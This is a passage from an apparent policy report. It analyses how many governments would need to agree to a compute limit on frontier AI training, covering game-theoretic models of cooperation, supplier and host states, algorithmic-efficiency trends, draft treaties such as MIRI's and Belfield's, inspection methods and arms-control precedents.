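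So host states already do part of the enforcement, and the American threat works on them mainly because they want more chips. But a host that already had enough chips could shelter a customer that defied the limit, just as the UAE could shelter a developer that moved there. If the 36,000 B200s were in place in Malaysia, the customer would have its model 177 days later, though Malaysia would probably decide that the rent wasn't worth losing its data center industry.

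How much a host's consent matters therefore depends on how many chips it already has. If all its data centers together couldn't complete a run above the limit in nine months, the supplier states don't need its agreement as long as they watch new deliveries. Once it has enough chips for such a run, somebody must be able to inspect its data centers and switch them off, and only the host can allow that. As with havens, the number of such hosts grows as the limit gets lower.

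The American rule is also narrower than a common limit would have to be. It depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, so a French, Saudi or American developer could rent 145,000 H100s from a data center in Norway without triggering the remote-access provision, whatever model it planned to train. If the United States refused to join the limit, a host state that wanted to stop an American customer would have to disconnect the servers itself and risk losing its supply of chips.

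## Calculating how many governments must agree

How many governments must agree to a limit depends on whether one refusal eliminates the benefit of everyone else's restraint or only reduces it. Economists have studied both situations in work on public goods, which are benefits nobody can be excluded from, such as a stable climate.

### Weakest links and best shots

Models of public goods usually add up what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as a sea wall protects an island only to the height of its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides. For example, if several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, one success is enough. In the table, xᵢ is what party i contributes.

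| Rule | What everyone gets | Ordinary example | Closest match in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting carbon emissions | Reducing the number of risky training runs |
| Weakest link | The smallest xᵢ | Eradicating a disease | Keeping a dangerous model's weights unpublished |
| Best shot | The largest xᵢ | Finding a vaccine | Denying a newcomer a part it can't do without |

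A review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* illustrates the difference between the sum and the weakest link. The world could deal with climate change without Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little to affect the climate much. But polio isn't eradicated until it is gone from every country, however small.

The weakest-link rule applies to open release, because one published copy gives everyone access. For training, the right rule depends on the limit's purpose. The sum is the better model if the limit is meant to slow a race, but the weakest-link rule applies if the fear is that one system could escape its developer's control and do worldwide damage.

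Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and by more under the best-shot rule. A party that slackens under the weakest-link rule loses the benefit itself, because nobody else can make up the difference. Under the best-shot rule, each party hopes that another will contribute. Supplier states face that temptation, because if South Korea withholds memory from a newcomer, the Netherlands can keep selling lithography machines and still be safe from the newcomer's model.

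### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied cases in which any one member of a group can act for all of them. Suppose that several developers each hold a model whose publication would do more harm than good. Each of them honestly estimates the value of publishing, makes a random error, and publishes if the estimate comes out positive. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging publication to be beneficial, the probability that at least one of N developers publishes is:

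1 − (1 − p)^N

In the main example, the harm is as large as the typical error, which makes p about 16%. The chance of a mistaken release is about 29% with two developers, 50% with four, and more than 90% with fifteen.

The model assumes that nobody is greedy or reckless, so it suits open release better than training. Developers often publish weights because they sincerely believe openness does good, whereas a frontier training run is usually a commercial investment. The model also assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same safety tests and follow one another's work, so their errors probably overlap, and the true risk from fifteen of them would be lower than the formula suggests.

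For open release, the relevant N is the number of parties that hold a copy or could make one, which can be much larger than the number of governments. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine that a count of governments would not have included, then pieced together the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was harming democracy.

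The curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give two examples, a treaty that every signatory must ratify and vetoes in the UN Security Council, and show that these cases are formally the same with the sign changed. Each additional government that must ratify a limit might therefore block a good agreement through an honest mistake about its value. This is a reason to require few governments to ratify, even if all of them mean well.

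Bostrom and colleagues propose that a party should act alone only if its estimate exceeds a threshold that rises with the size of the group. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support such a rule, and points out that they concede this. The objection is fair against a general habit of conformity, since many useful inventions began with somebody who ignored the consensus. It is weaker against a limit on a particular model known to be dangerous, because the formula takes the harm as given.

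### Why two countries can manage what five can't

No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asked how many countries could sustain full cooperation if each was free to stay out and members' only way to punish a country for leaving was to abandon their own restraint.

In his model, z is the number of countries that hold back. A country that doesn't hold back gets bz, and one that does gets −c + dz, where c is the cost of restraint and b and d measure the benefit from each country's restraint. In one example, b and d are 3 and c is 4.

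Two countries each get 2 if both hold back and 0 if neither does. If only one breaks out, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. The other country can then raise its payoff to 0 by breaking out too, so its threat to do so is believable. Compared with continued cooperation, the country that broke out first gains 1 for a single round and then loses 2 in every later round, so a patient government does better to hold back.

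With five countries, full cooperation is worth 11 to each, far more than before. If one leaves, it gets 12 and the remaining four still get 8 each. They could punish it by giving up their restraint, but their payoffs would then fall from 8 to 0, so the country that left can safely assume they won't. A second and a third country can reason the same way. The treaty then shrinks to two members, who get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each.

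The general condition for full cooperation is N ≤ (b + c)/d. Two countries always satisfy it, but three may not. Barrett also found that large groups can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a grave danger will unite many governments.

The model supports counting by government, but its assumptions are generous. It assumes that all countries are identical, that they can see what the others do, and that a country that has been cheated can always retaliate in the next round. A government might hide a training run for months, and if the resulting AI system gave it a lasting military advantage, there might be no next round in which to punish it. The model also assumes that the good follows the sum rule. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the four remaining countries would gain nothing by continuing to cooperate, so they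 would stop at once, and the threat of collapse would be believable for a group of any size. That threat would help deter a member from defecting deliberately, but the agreement would also collapse if a member defected by mistake.

Treaties often reduce the risk of going first by specifying how many states must ratify before any is bound. A limit on frontier training could require ratification by both the United States and China, so that neither would have to hold back while the other decided. Barrett (2005), in *The theory of international environmental agreements*, notes that most treaties end up with more parties than the minimum, which suggests that such clauses mainly help governments to coordinate. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer relies on trade sanctions between members and non-members to deter free riders, and chip licenses could serve the same purpose for AI. Barrett also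 discusses a trade-off between the depth and breadth of cooperation, since a treaty with demanding terms may have to do without some members.

### Small groups in the laboratory

The number of players has an even sharper effect in experiments on weakest-link games. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* summarizes studies in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and the lowest choice affects everyone's pay. In Weber's version, everyone earns 90 cents if all choose 7. A player who chooses 7 loses 30 cents if somebody else chooses 1, while a player who chooses 1 always earns 30 cents.

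By the fifth round, 86% of pairs had reached the best outcome, compared with 18% of groups of three and none of the groups of six or more. Nobody in this game gains by undercutting the others, so the failures come entirely from players' doubt about what the others will do. Governments can talk and sign documents, which ought to help, but Weber notes that large groups have trouble coordinating even when they can communicate.

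Weber then started with pairs and added players one or a few at a time until there were twelve. When the newcomers had seen the earlier results, several groups kept their minimum above 1, and some reached 7. In groups that began with twelve players, the minimum never got above 1. An experiment with students playing for cents is weak evidence about how great powers would behave, but the result favors starting with two governments and admitting others once the arrangement has a track record.

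Even a very good bargain can nearly fail. Barrett estimates in *Global Disease Eradication* that the benefits of eradicating smallpox were about 90 times the cost. Yet the World Health Organization approved the first budget by only two votes, and for seven years cash donations totaled less than $200,000 a year. He also shows that the last country with a disease may have less reason to eliminate it than the others had, because their success protects it from imported infections. The last developer outside an AI limit would be even more tempted to hold out, since it could sell something that nobody else was allowed to make.

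### The arithmetic of independent refusals

The probabilities below are illustrations, because nobody has measured how likely a government or a company is to refuse a limit on frontier AI. The calculation uses fifteen firms, a round number close to the sixteen developers within about a year of the frontier.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that everyone complies |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen firms, each refusing with probability 10% | 0.9^15 | 21% |
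| Two governments, each refusing with probability 10% | 0.9^2 | 81% |
| Two governments, each refusing with probability 55% | 0.45^2 | 20% |
| Two governments at 10%, each of fifteen firms held with 99% reliability | 0.9^2 × 0.99^15 | 70% |
| The same, with 95% reliability | 0.9^2 × 0.95^15 | 38% |
| Seven governments, each refusing with probability 10% | 0.9^7 | 48% |

The only numerical argument for counting governments is the gain from 21% to 81%, which assumes that a government is no more likely to refuse than a firm. The advantage disappears if each government has a 55% chance of refusing, which is plausible for governments that think they are in a race.

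Imperfect control over firms also reduces the gain. If governments hold each firm with 99% reliability, fifteen chances of failure lower the total from 81% to 70%. At about 91% reliability, two governments do no better than fifteen volunteers. These figures may be too pessimistic, because most of the firms would have complied anyway. If only the one in ten that wanted to refuse tested the government's control, 99% reliability would leave the total at about 80%.

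The last row is for a limit that needs the consent of the United States, China, the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. But not every supplier state has to agree. Suppose that three of them each control an indispensable step, and that each will independently withhold it from a newcomer with probability 70%. Any one of them is enough to stop the newcomer, so the plan works 97% of the time, compared with 34% if it needed all three. Adding a supplier therefore raises the chance of success if it gives the coalition another way to stop a newcomer, but lowers it if the treaty can't enter into force without that supplier's signature.

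### When refusals are linked

These calculations assume that decisions are independent, but rivals' decisions are linked. If the fifteen firms refused only when a breakthrough at one of them made them all refuse, and this happened 10% of the time, all fifteen would comply with probability 90%. The figure for two independent governments, each with a 10% chance of refusing, is 81%. The probability that two such governments both comply must lie between 80% and 90%, however their refusals are linked, while for fifteen firms with the same individual odds it can be anywhere from 0 to 90%. The number of firms is therefore a poor guide to the odds unless one also knows how closely the firms follow one another.

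A more serious problem is that each party may wait for the other. Suppose a government values a mutual limit at 10, regards holding back alone as a loss of 20, and counts refusal as 0. If it thinks the other side will comply with probability p, it should join only if

10p − 20(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above two-thirds. Two governments that each put the other's chance of compliance at 60% will both refuse, although both would prefer the mutual limit. Better inspection could raise both estimates to 70%, and both would then join. With fifteen firms and the same payoffs, each would have to be about 97% sure of every one of the other fourteen. Small numbers still help here, though less through luck than because it is easier to reassure one rival than fourteen.

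If both China and the United States must consent, each can demand something in return. China could ask for chips or for concessions over Taiwan, and the United States could ask for something unrelated. A single company's refusal seldom involves a territorial dispute. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States, so an American threat to cut off supplies should be more effective than a Chinese one. But American companies would have more existing business to lose if a limit hurt sales, because China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

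### Whose consent and whose help

A government's consent is necessary if it could refuse and then exceed the limit before the others could stop it. If it couldn't get far alone but others could use its factories or data centers, its help is necessary only for enforcement. The table shows the results of this test for a training run the size of Grok 4's, with 145,000 H100s running for 100 days.

| Coalition | What it covers | What escapes | Needed for consent | Needed only for enforcement |
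|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Six of the sixteen leading developers; nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute | Ten Chinese developers about half a year behind | United States | None |
| With China | All sixteen developers; more than four-fifths of compute | Newcomers, firms that relocate, and data centers in other countries | United States, China | None |
| With supplier states | New chips and chipmaking tools for everyone else | Chips already installed elsewhere, and smuggled ones | United States, China | South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany |
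| With host states | Large data centers in other countries | Hidden clusters, stolen weights and models already published | United States, China, and any host that would rather lose future chips than comply | Other large hosts, such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Singapore |

The coverage assumes that each member can bind its own developers. The United States can't yet do so for training, so until Congress acts, its entry under "consent" is closer to six companies than to one government.

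Coverage rises much more from the first row to the second than at any later step. But if two governments agreed and did nothing else, they would soon face newcomers equipped with Nvidia chips, so the supplier states have to join before those newcomers place their orders.

Host states are the uncertain part of the table. The UAE appears under enforcement on the assumption that it wouldn't give up future American chips to keep one model. Whether a state belongs in one or the other of the last two columns therefore depends on a judgment about what its government wants, and a war or a change of ruler could move it between them.

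### How the count grows as training gets cheaper

All these answers are for a training run of fixed size. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, through better model designs, data and training methods. This is usually called progress in algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to one-third of its previous level each year, the 145,000 chips become about 5,400 after three years. If it falls to one-sixth each year, they become about 670.

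| Compute for a fixed capability falls | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold a year | 80,000 | 44,000 | 24,000 |
| 3-fold a year | 48,000 | 16,000 | 5,400 |
| 6-fold a year | 24,000 | 4,000 | 670 |

The true rate is very uncertain. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed more than 200 test results from language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. Their 95% range of 5 to 14 months implies a yearly reduction of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. After three years, the number of chips needed would be 24,000 at the slowest of these rates and about 1,000 at the fastest.

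Their data measure how well models predict text and end before much of the recent progress in training models to reason. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from methods that help large models more than small ones. A holdout with a few thousand chips might therefore benefit less than these averages imply.

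A determined developer could also start from fewer than 145,000 H100s. With 8-bit arithmetic and nine months of running time, the reference run needs about 27,000 today. After three years, it would need about 1,000 at the 3-fold rate or 125 at the 6-fold rate.

Inspectors would lose the ability to find such runs well before that. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find undisguised data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. An automated classifier they cite recognized every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Without 8-bit arithmetic or a longer run, the reference run would drop below 10,000 chips in about two and a half years at the 3-fold rate and a year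 and a half at the 6-fold rate. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if its owners were actively hiding it.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking and on-site monitoring to remain more effective, because inspectors can watch each chip whatever the size of the cluster. If suppliers tracked every new chip from the start, governments would need to search only for chips already in circulation. But on the order of a million chips have owners that outsiders cannot trace. A million H100s would be enough for seven reference runs today, about 190 if each run needed 5,400 chips, and about 1,500 if each needed 670.

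The list of governments grows for the same reason. After three years at the 3-fold rate, reaching the reference capability would take a little under 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By late 2026, as many as 21 organizations in four countries had probably passed half that amount, and almost any rich country already has enough chips for the full run. France and Saudi Arabia would join the United States and China as governments whose consent is necessary. Hosts such as the UAE would also move into this group from the enforcement column, because cutting off their future chips would no longer prevent the run. At the 6-fold rate, a Chinese company could rent enough computing power at one foreign site without reaching the American licensing threshold of about 750 H100s.

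### Limits that follow the frontier

This growth in the count affects limits meant to keep a particular capability out of reach. If governments instead banned training runs above a fixed 5 × 10^26 FLOP, better algorithms wouldn't reduce the number of chips needed to break the rule, but developers could obey it and still build much stronger models every year. To hold capability constant at the 3-fold rate of algorithmic progress, governments would have to cut the cap to a third each year, and after each cut more countries would have enough chips to break it.

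A limit can also be relative, such as a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, very few governments will be able to host a run near that size, and the number that must agree might stay at two for years. A relative limit suits people who mainly fear the newest and strongest systems, but it does nothing about the growing number of developers that can reproduce the previous year's systems.

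A relative limit stays effective only while the leaders keep advancing. If they stopped, everyone else would need less compute each year to match them. An agreement to slow down falls between these cases. If the largest permitted run doubled every year, it would take about 1.2 million H100s after three years, still beyond the reach of most countries, while a model as good as Grok 4 might take 5,400.

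If two governments began a complete halt, they would therefore have perhaps one to three years to bring in the others before small, hidden runs became practical. Governments might lengthen that period by restricting research on more efficient training, a possibility that Koopmanschap and Barten leave for future work. The restrictions would have to cover individual researchers as well as data centers, and in the United States they would probably face the same free-speech objections as a ban on publishing weights.

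## Draft agreements and the governments they require

Several researchers have drafted agreements on frontier AI or on the chips it needs. The drafts differ on which governments should sign first, what members would have to give up, and how members should treat non-members.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. The agreement would start with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Either country could veto the decisions of a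 technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Other states could join as parties without a vote, and the council could later admit some of them as members.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore want every country to join eventually.

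The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, and each party has 120 days to find and register such clusters. The draft also restricts research on better training methods.

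By the formula used throughout, about 290 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Most governments could obtain that many, so a treaty that takes effect with two signatures would need nearly every country's cooperation to work. But the low ceiling would delay more capable models even if the research ban failed. If training became three times as efficient each year, it would still take between five and six years before a permitted run could produce a model as good as Grok 4.

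Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. Selling chipmaking machines would require the consent of both the United States and China, because a factory could keep producing chips for years after its owner left the agreement. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. They would also need permission to sell outsiders ordinary chips made by 28-nanometer or finer processes, including the processors in phones and laptops. This last restriction is probably the draft's strongest inducement to join, since a government can do without a frontier laboratory much more easily than without phones.

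If trade measures failed, a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging the project by hacking, seizing its chips and, as a last resort, bombing its data centers. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. Members that cheat and states that leave could face the same actions. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

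The United States and China seem very unlikely to comply with that last requirement. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite the threat of sanctions. Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. The threat of bombing might deter a small state with no powerful ally, but it can't replace the consent of a major power.

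Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, so the draft borrows a solution from nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

### An agreement among the states that make chips

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would begin with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He thinks it would need no other active participants because companies in those five control the supply of advanced chips. To import those chips in large numbers, a state would first need an international agency modeled on the IAEA to certify that it regulated its frontier developers properly.

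The agreement requires much less than MIRI's and sets no ceiling on training. Developers planning training runs above a threshold, initially about 10^26 FLOP, would have to assess the risks, protect the model from theft and let outsiders test it. Belfield expects importers to accept these conditions because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state that bought one generation would still need the next. The members would start by giving each chip a unique identity and recording who owns it. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough for a first registry.

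China would probably stay outside the agreement, at least at first. Belfield points out that American export controls already deny it advanced chips, so joining would offer a way to regain access. But China already has ten developers within about a year of the frontier and enough chips for a dozen training runs like Grok 4's. So the five signatories could set conditions for most newcomers, but they couldn't impose a limit on China.

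Belfield's plan also depends on American policy. The United States recently let two Emirati companies buy advanced chips without a license, and the known terms do not limit what the companies may train. The United States has the leverage he describes but is using it for other purposes.

### Starting with middle powers

Other proposals start with middle powers, which are wealthy or influential states other than the two AI leaders, the United States and China. Under a blueprint from Oxford researchers, a group of middle powers would develop advanced AI jointly, and the project could begin without either leader's signature.

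A joint project wouldn't restrict anyone outside it. It would add a developer near the frontier, which would be another potential holdout unless the project's members agreed to a common limit. The project would still depend on imported chips. South Korea's order from Nvidia would be enough for more than four reference runs at once, but the United States could stop the deliveries.

The project's main contribution to a limit would be indirect. Countries with their own capable developer would have something to offer in negotiations and less reason to fear being cut off from American models. Middle powers also control much of the supply chain. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together withheld chipmaking machines and memory chips until both leaders agreed to talk, they would have considerable leverage, though most of them depend on the United States for their defense.

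| Draft | Who has to sign first | What it limits | Reason to join | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | All training above 10^24 FLOP | Access to chips; safety from attack | No AI chips or chipmaking machines; sabotage or force as a last resort |
| Belfield | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Unregulated training above about 10^26 FLOP | Access to each new generation of chips | No large purchases of advanced chips until certified |
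| Joint development | Several middle powers | Nothing outside the project | A share in an advanced model | None |

### How the ceiling changes the list of governments

Four of the eight plans Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a numerical ceiling. MIRI's is 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25, while Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre both propose 10^27, twice the size of Grok 4's run.

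The plans with the two highest ceilings also cap how fast a cluster may compute, which makes them stricter than the ceilings alone suggest. Miotti and colleagues set the cap at the top speed of about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets it at the top speed of about 100,000. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed cap would constrain a developer long before the ceiling did. With 100,000 H100s, the same amount of computing would take about 290 days.

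A cap of about 10,000 H100s is also close to the size of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. Members could therefore use satellites to look for violations in a country that hadn't joined, at least if nobody was deliberately hiding the site. Under MIRI's ceiling, most of the search would be for clusters that no satellite can identify, and it would depend on local police, sales records and informants. A coalition needs more active help from each host government as the ceiling gets lower.

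### What the signatories would have to inspect

To verify compliance, governments would have to account for existing chips, watch the factories that make new ones, and check how large data centers are used. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight plans, seven of which include data center inspections but only three of which include export controls on AI chips. They find that the plans focus more on facilities already under monitoring than on new or hidden chips.

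**Data centers.** Inspectors could learn a lot about a site without reading a developer's code by measuring its power use and network traffic, or by repeating a sample of the computations its operator declared and comparing the results. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would hinder training more than answering users' questions because training requires chips to exchange much more data. If these methods left too much doubt, the operator would have to turn the machines off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off. Chips that securely reported their own use would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect that developing a version able to resist a capable government would take two to five years.

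Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory, through packaging and assembly, to a registered data center. American inspectors would need to enter SMIC's and CXMT's plants, and Chinese inspectors would need access to TSMC's and Micron's, whose know-how the United States has spent years trying to keep from China. Under MIRI's draft, a factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.

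**Existing chips** are the hardest to verify. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large data centers, and found sites holding about 15% of the world's 20 million AI chips. It can name the owners of most of the others, but inspectors would also need to know which buildings the chips are in. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Satellites can photograph these buildings without anyone's permission, but aircraft need access to a country's airspace, and its utilities hold the electricity records.

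China would have to declare hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled into the country in violation of American law. It might well refuse unless Washington first promised not to confiscate the chips or prosecute the buyers.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would each check that the other had searched its own territory honestly. MIRI's draft relies on both countries' intelligence agencies, whistleblowers (who would be offered asylum), and "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

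A serious flaw in that procedure is that each challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is modeled, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Ongoing monitoring of declared data centers wouldn't need repeated votes, but it wouldn't reveal undeclared sites.

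### Why two governments may be harder to bring together than fifteen firms

Developers compete for customers and staff, but the United States and China are also military rivals, and each has its own reasons to dislike a freeze.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead and that inspections could expose secrets. China would be left with older models and, by one estimate, a sixteenth of America's training compute. But a freeze would stop the United States from getting further ahead, which might appeal to a Chinese government that expected to fall behind.

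Both countries have also resisted inspections in the past. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control for much of the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers also have secrets to protect, and much of their advantage may lie in training methods that a competitor could copy after seeing them once.

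### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The talks so far have avoided the main question. On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term, and China called it the "AI Dialogue". The next exchange was to take place by November, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported.

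Before Trump traveled to Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to avoid misunderstandings, exchange methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the warning channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. All of this could help governments negotiate a limit later, but none of it restricts training.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met for about an hour on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that AI shouldn't launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge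 of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work. An earlier understanding, from 2024, was that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

China's official account was broader. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That goal could justify a limit on training, but it does not commit China to anything specific.

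The US government doesn't intend to slow down. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the United States was tightening its limits on chips. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that the technology needed watching.

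Some of the companies sound more willing. Leaders of American laboratories have called on developers to coordinate their pace, and on November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that society shouldn't accept a "handover" to AI. VOA reports that he wanted researchers to leave the "default path". But a company gives up nothing by calling for a slowdown that depends on its rivals, and it can't negotiate inspections with Beijing.

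The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that their trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and that disputes over AI chips remain unresolved. An AI agreement could easily become part of a larger bargain over chips and tariffs, or fail if that bargain fails.

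### What arms control suggests

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that rival governments won't cooperate. They argue that if leaders believed superintelligence had even a 10% chance of killing everyone, no advantage from getting there first would justify the risk. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025. Their argument therefore explains why rivals might cooperate if they became more worried, but not what would persuade them that the danger is that great.

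The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did something like this for nuclear weapons. The following summer, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections to detect them. The first U.S.-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, covered launchers, which satellites could count. These precedents are a reason to set the ceiling high enough that it applies mainly to large data centers.

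The test ban also worked without every nuclear power taking part. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but radioactive fallout dropped sharply. Each test added fallout, so fewer tests meant less of it. A limit meant to reduce the number of risky training runs could work despite holdouts for the same reason.

The Soviet Union eventually accepted inspections as well. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors from each side stayed outside a missile plant in the other's country. They could weigh departing trucks and sometimes X-ray them, but couldn't enter the plant. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which took effect in December 1994, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. AI chips are harder to inspect because the same chip can do permitted or forbidden work, so inspectors would need to know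 what it was computing.

Without inspections, a government can sign a treaty and secretly violate it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program for nearly two decades. Two governments that signed an AI treaty on trust would face the same risk, and might not discover a violation until a prohibited model already existed.

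### The Montreal Protocol and trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better model for bringing in outsiders. It took effect once eleven states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. An AI treaty could likewise take effect once its members had, say, three-quarters of the world's AI compute. The United States could nearly meet that condition alone, so the treaty would also have to name China as a state that must ratify it first.

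Members of the protocol had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of refrigerators and other products containing the chemicals. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers. A country that complied without joining could be exempted, much as Belfield's agreement would admit any country that passed certification.

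Besides trade measures, the inducements included ten extra years for developing countries to comply and a fund that the members created in 1990 to help pay their costs. China joined in 1991, and India and South Korea in 1992. Every UN member state eventually joined.

The analogy is limited because chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, whereas a developer forbidden to train a larger model has nothing equivalent to offer. American officials had also calculated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country cut them. A country that stopped frontier training alone would lose customers and perhaps military power, while still facing most of the danger from other countries' models.

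Emissions of a banned chemical are also easier to detect than a banned training run. When emissions of one such chemical unexpectedly rose in the 2010s, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China without entering a factory there. A training run in an ordinary-looking building releases nothing that a neighboring country could measure.

### Rules written by a few governments

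States without frontier developers could reasonably object to obeying rules they had no part in writing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced this complaint for decades. It recognizes five nuclear powers, and every other member agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament. India called the treaty discriminatory and never signed it. Belfield expects similar criticism of his agreement, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent its conditions.

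MIRI's draft is fairer in one respect, because its ceiling also applies to the United States and China. But those two countries alone could amend the treaty, and their amendments would bind everyone. Other members could only make recommendations. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, even if its own government had no objection. Companies could also continue selling the models they already had, so a freeze would preserve the American lead in products.

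Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it accurately reflects who holds power, and that a treaty is easier to adjust quickly when few governments have to approve each change. The second point is a good reason to limit the number of vetoes, but members would still depend on Malaysian or Emirati officials to search for undeclared chips, and officials who consider the rules unjust may not search very hard.

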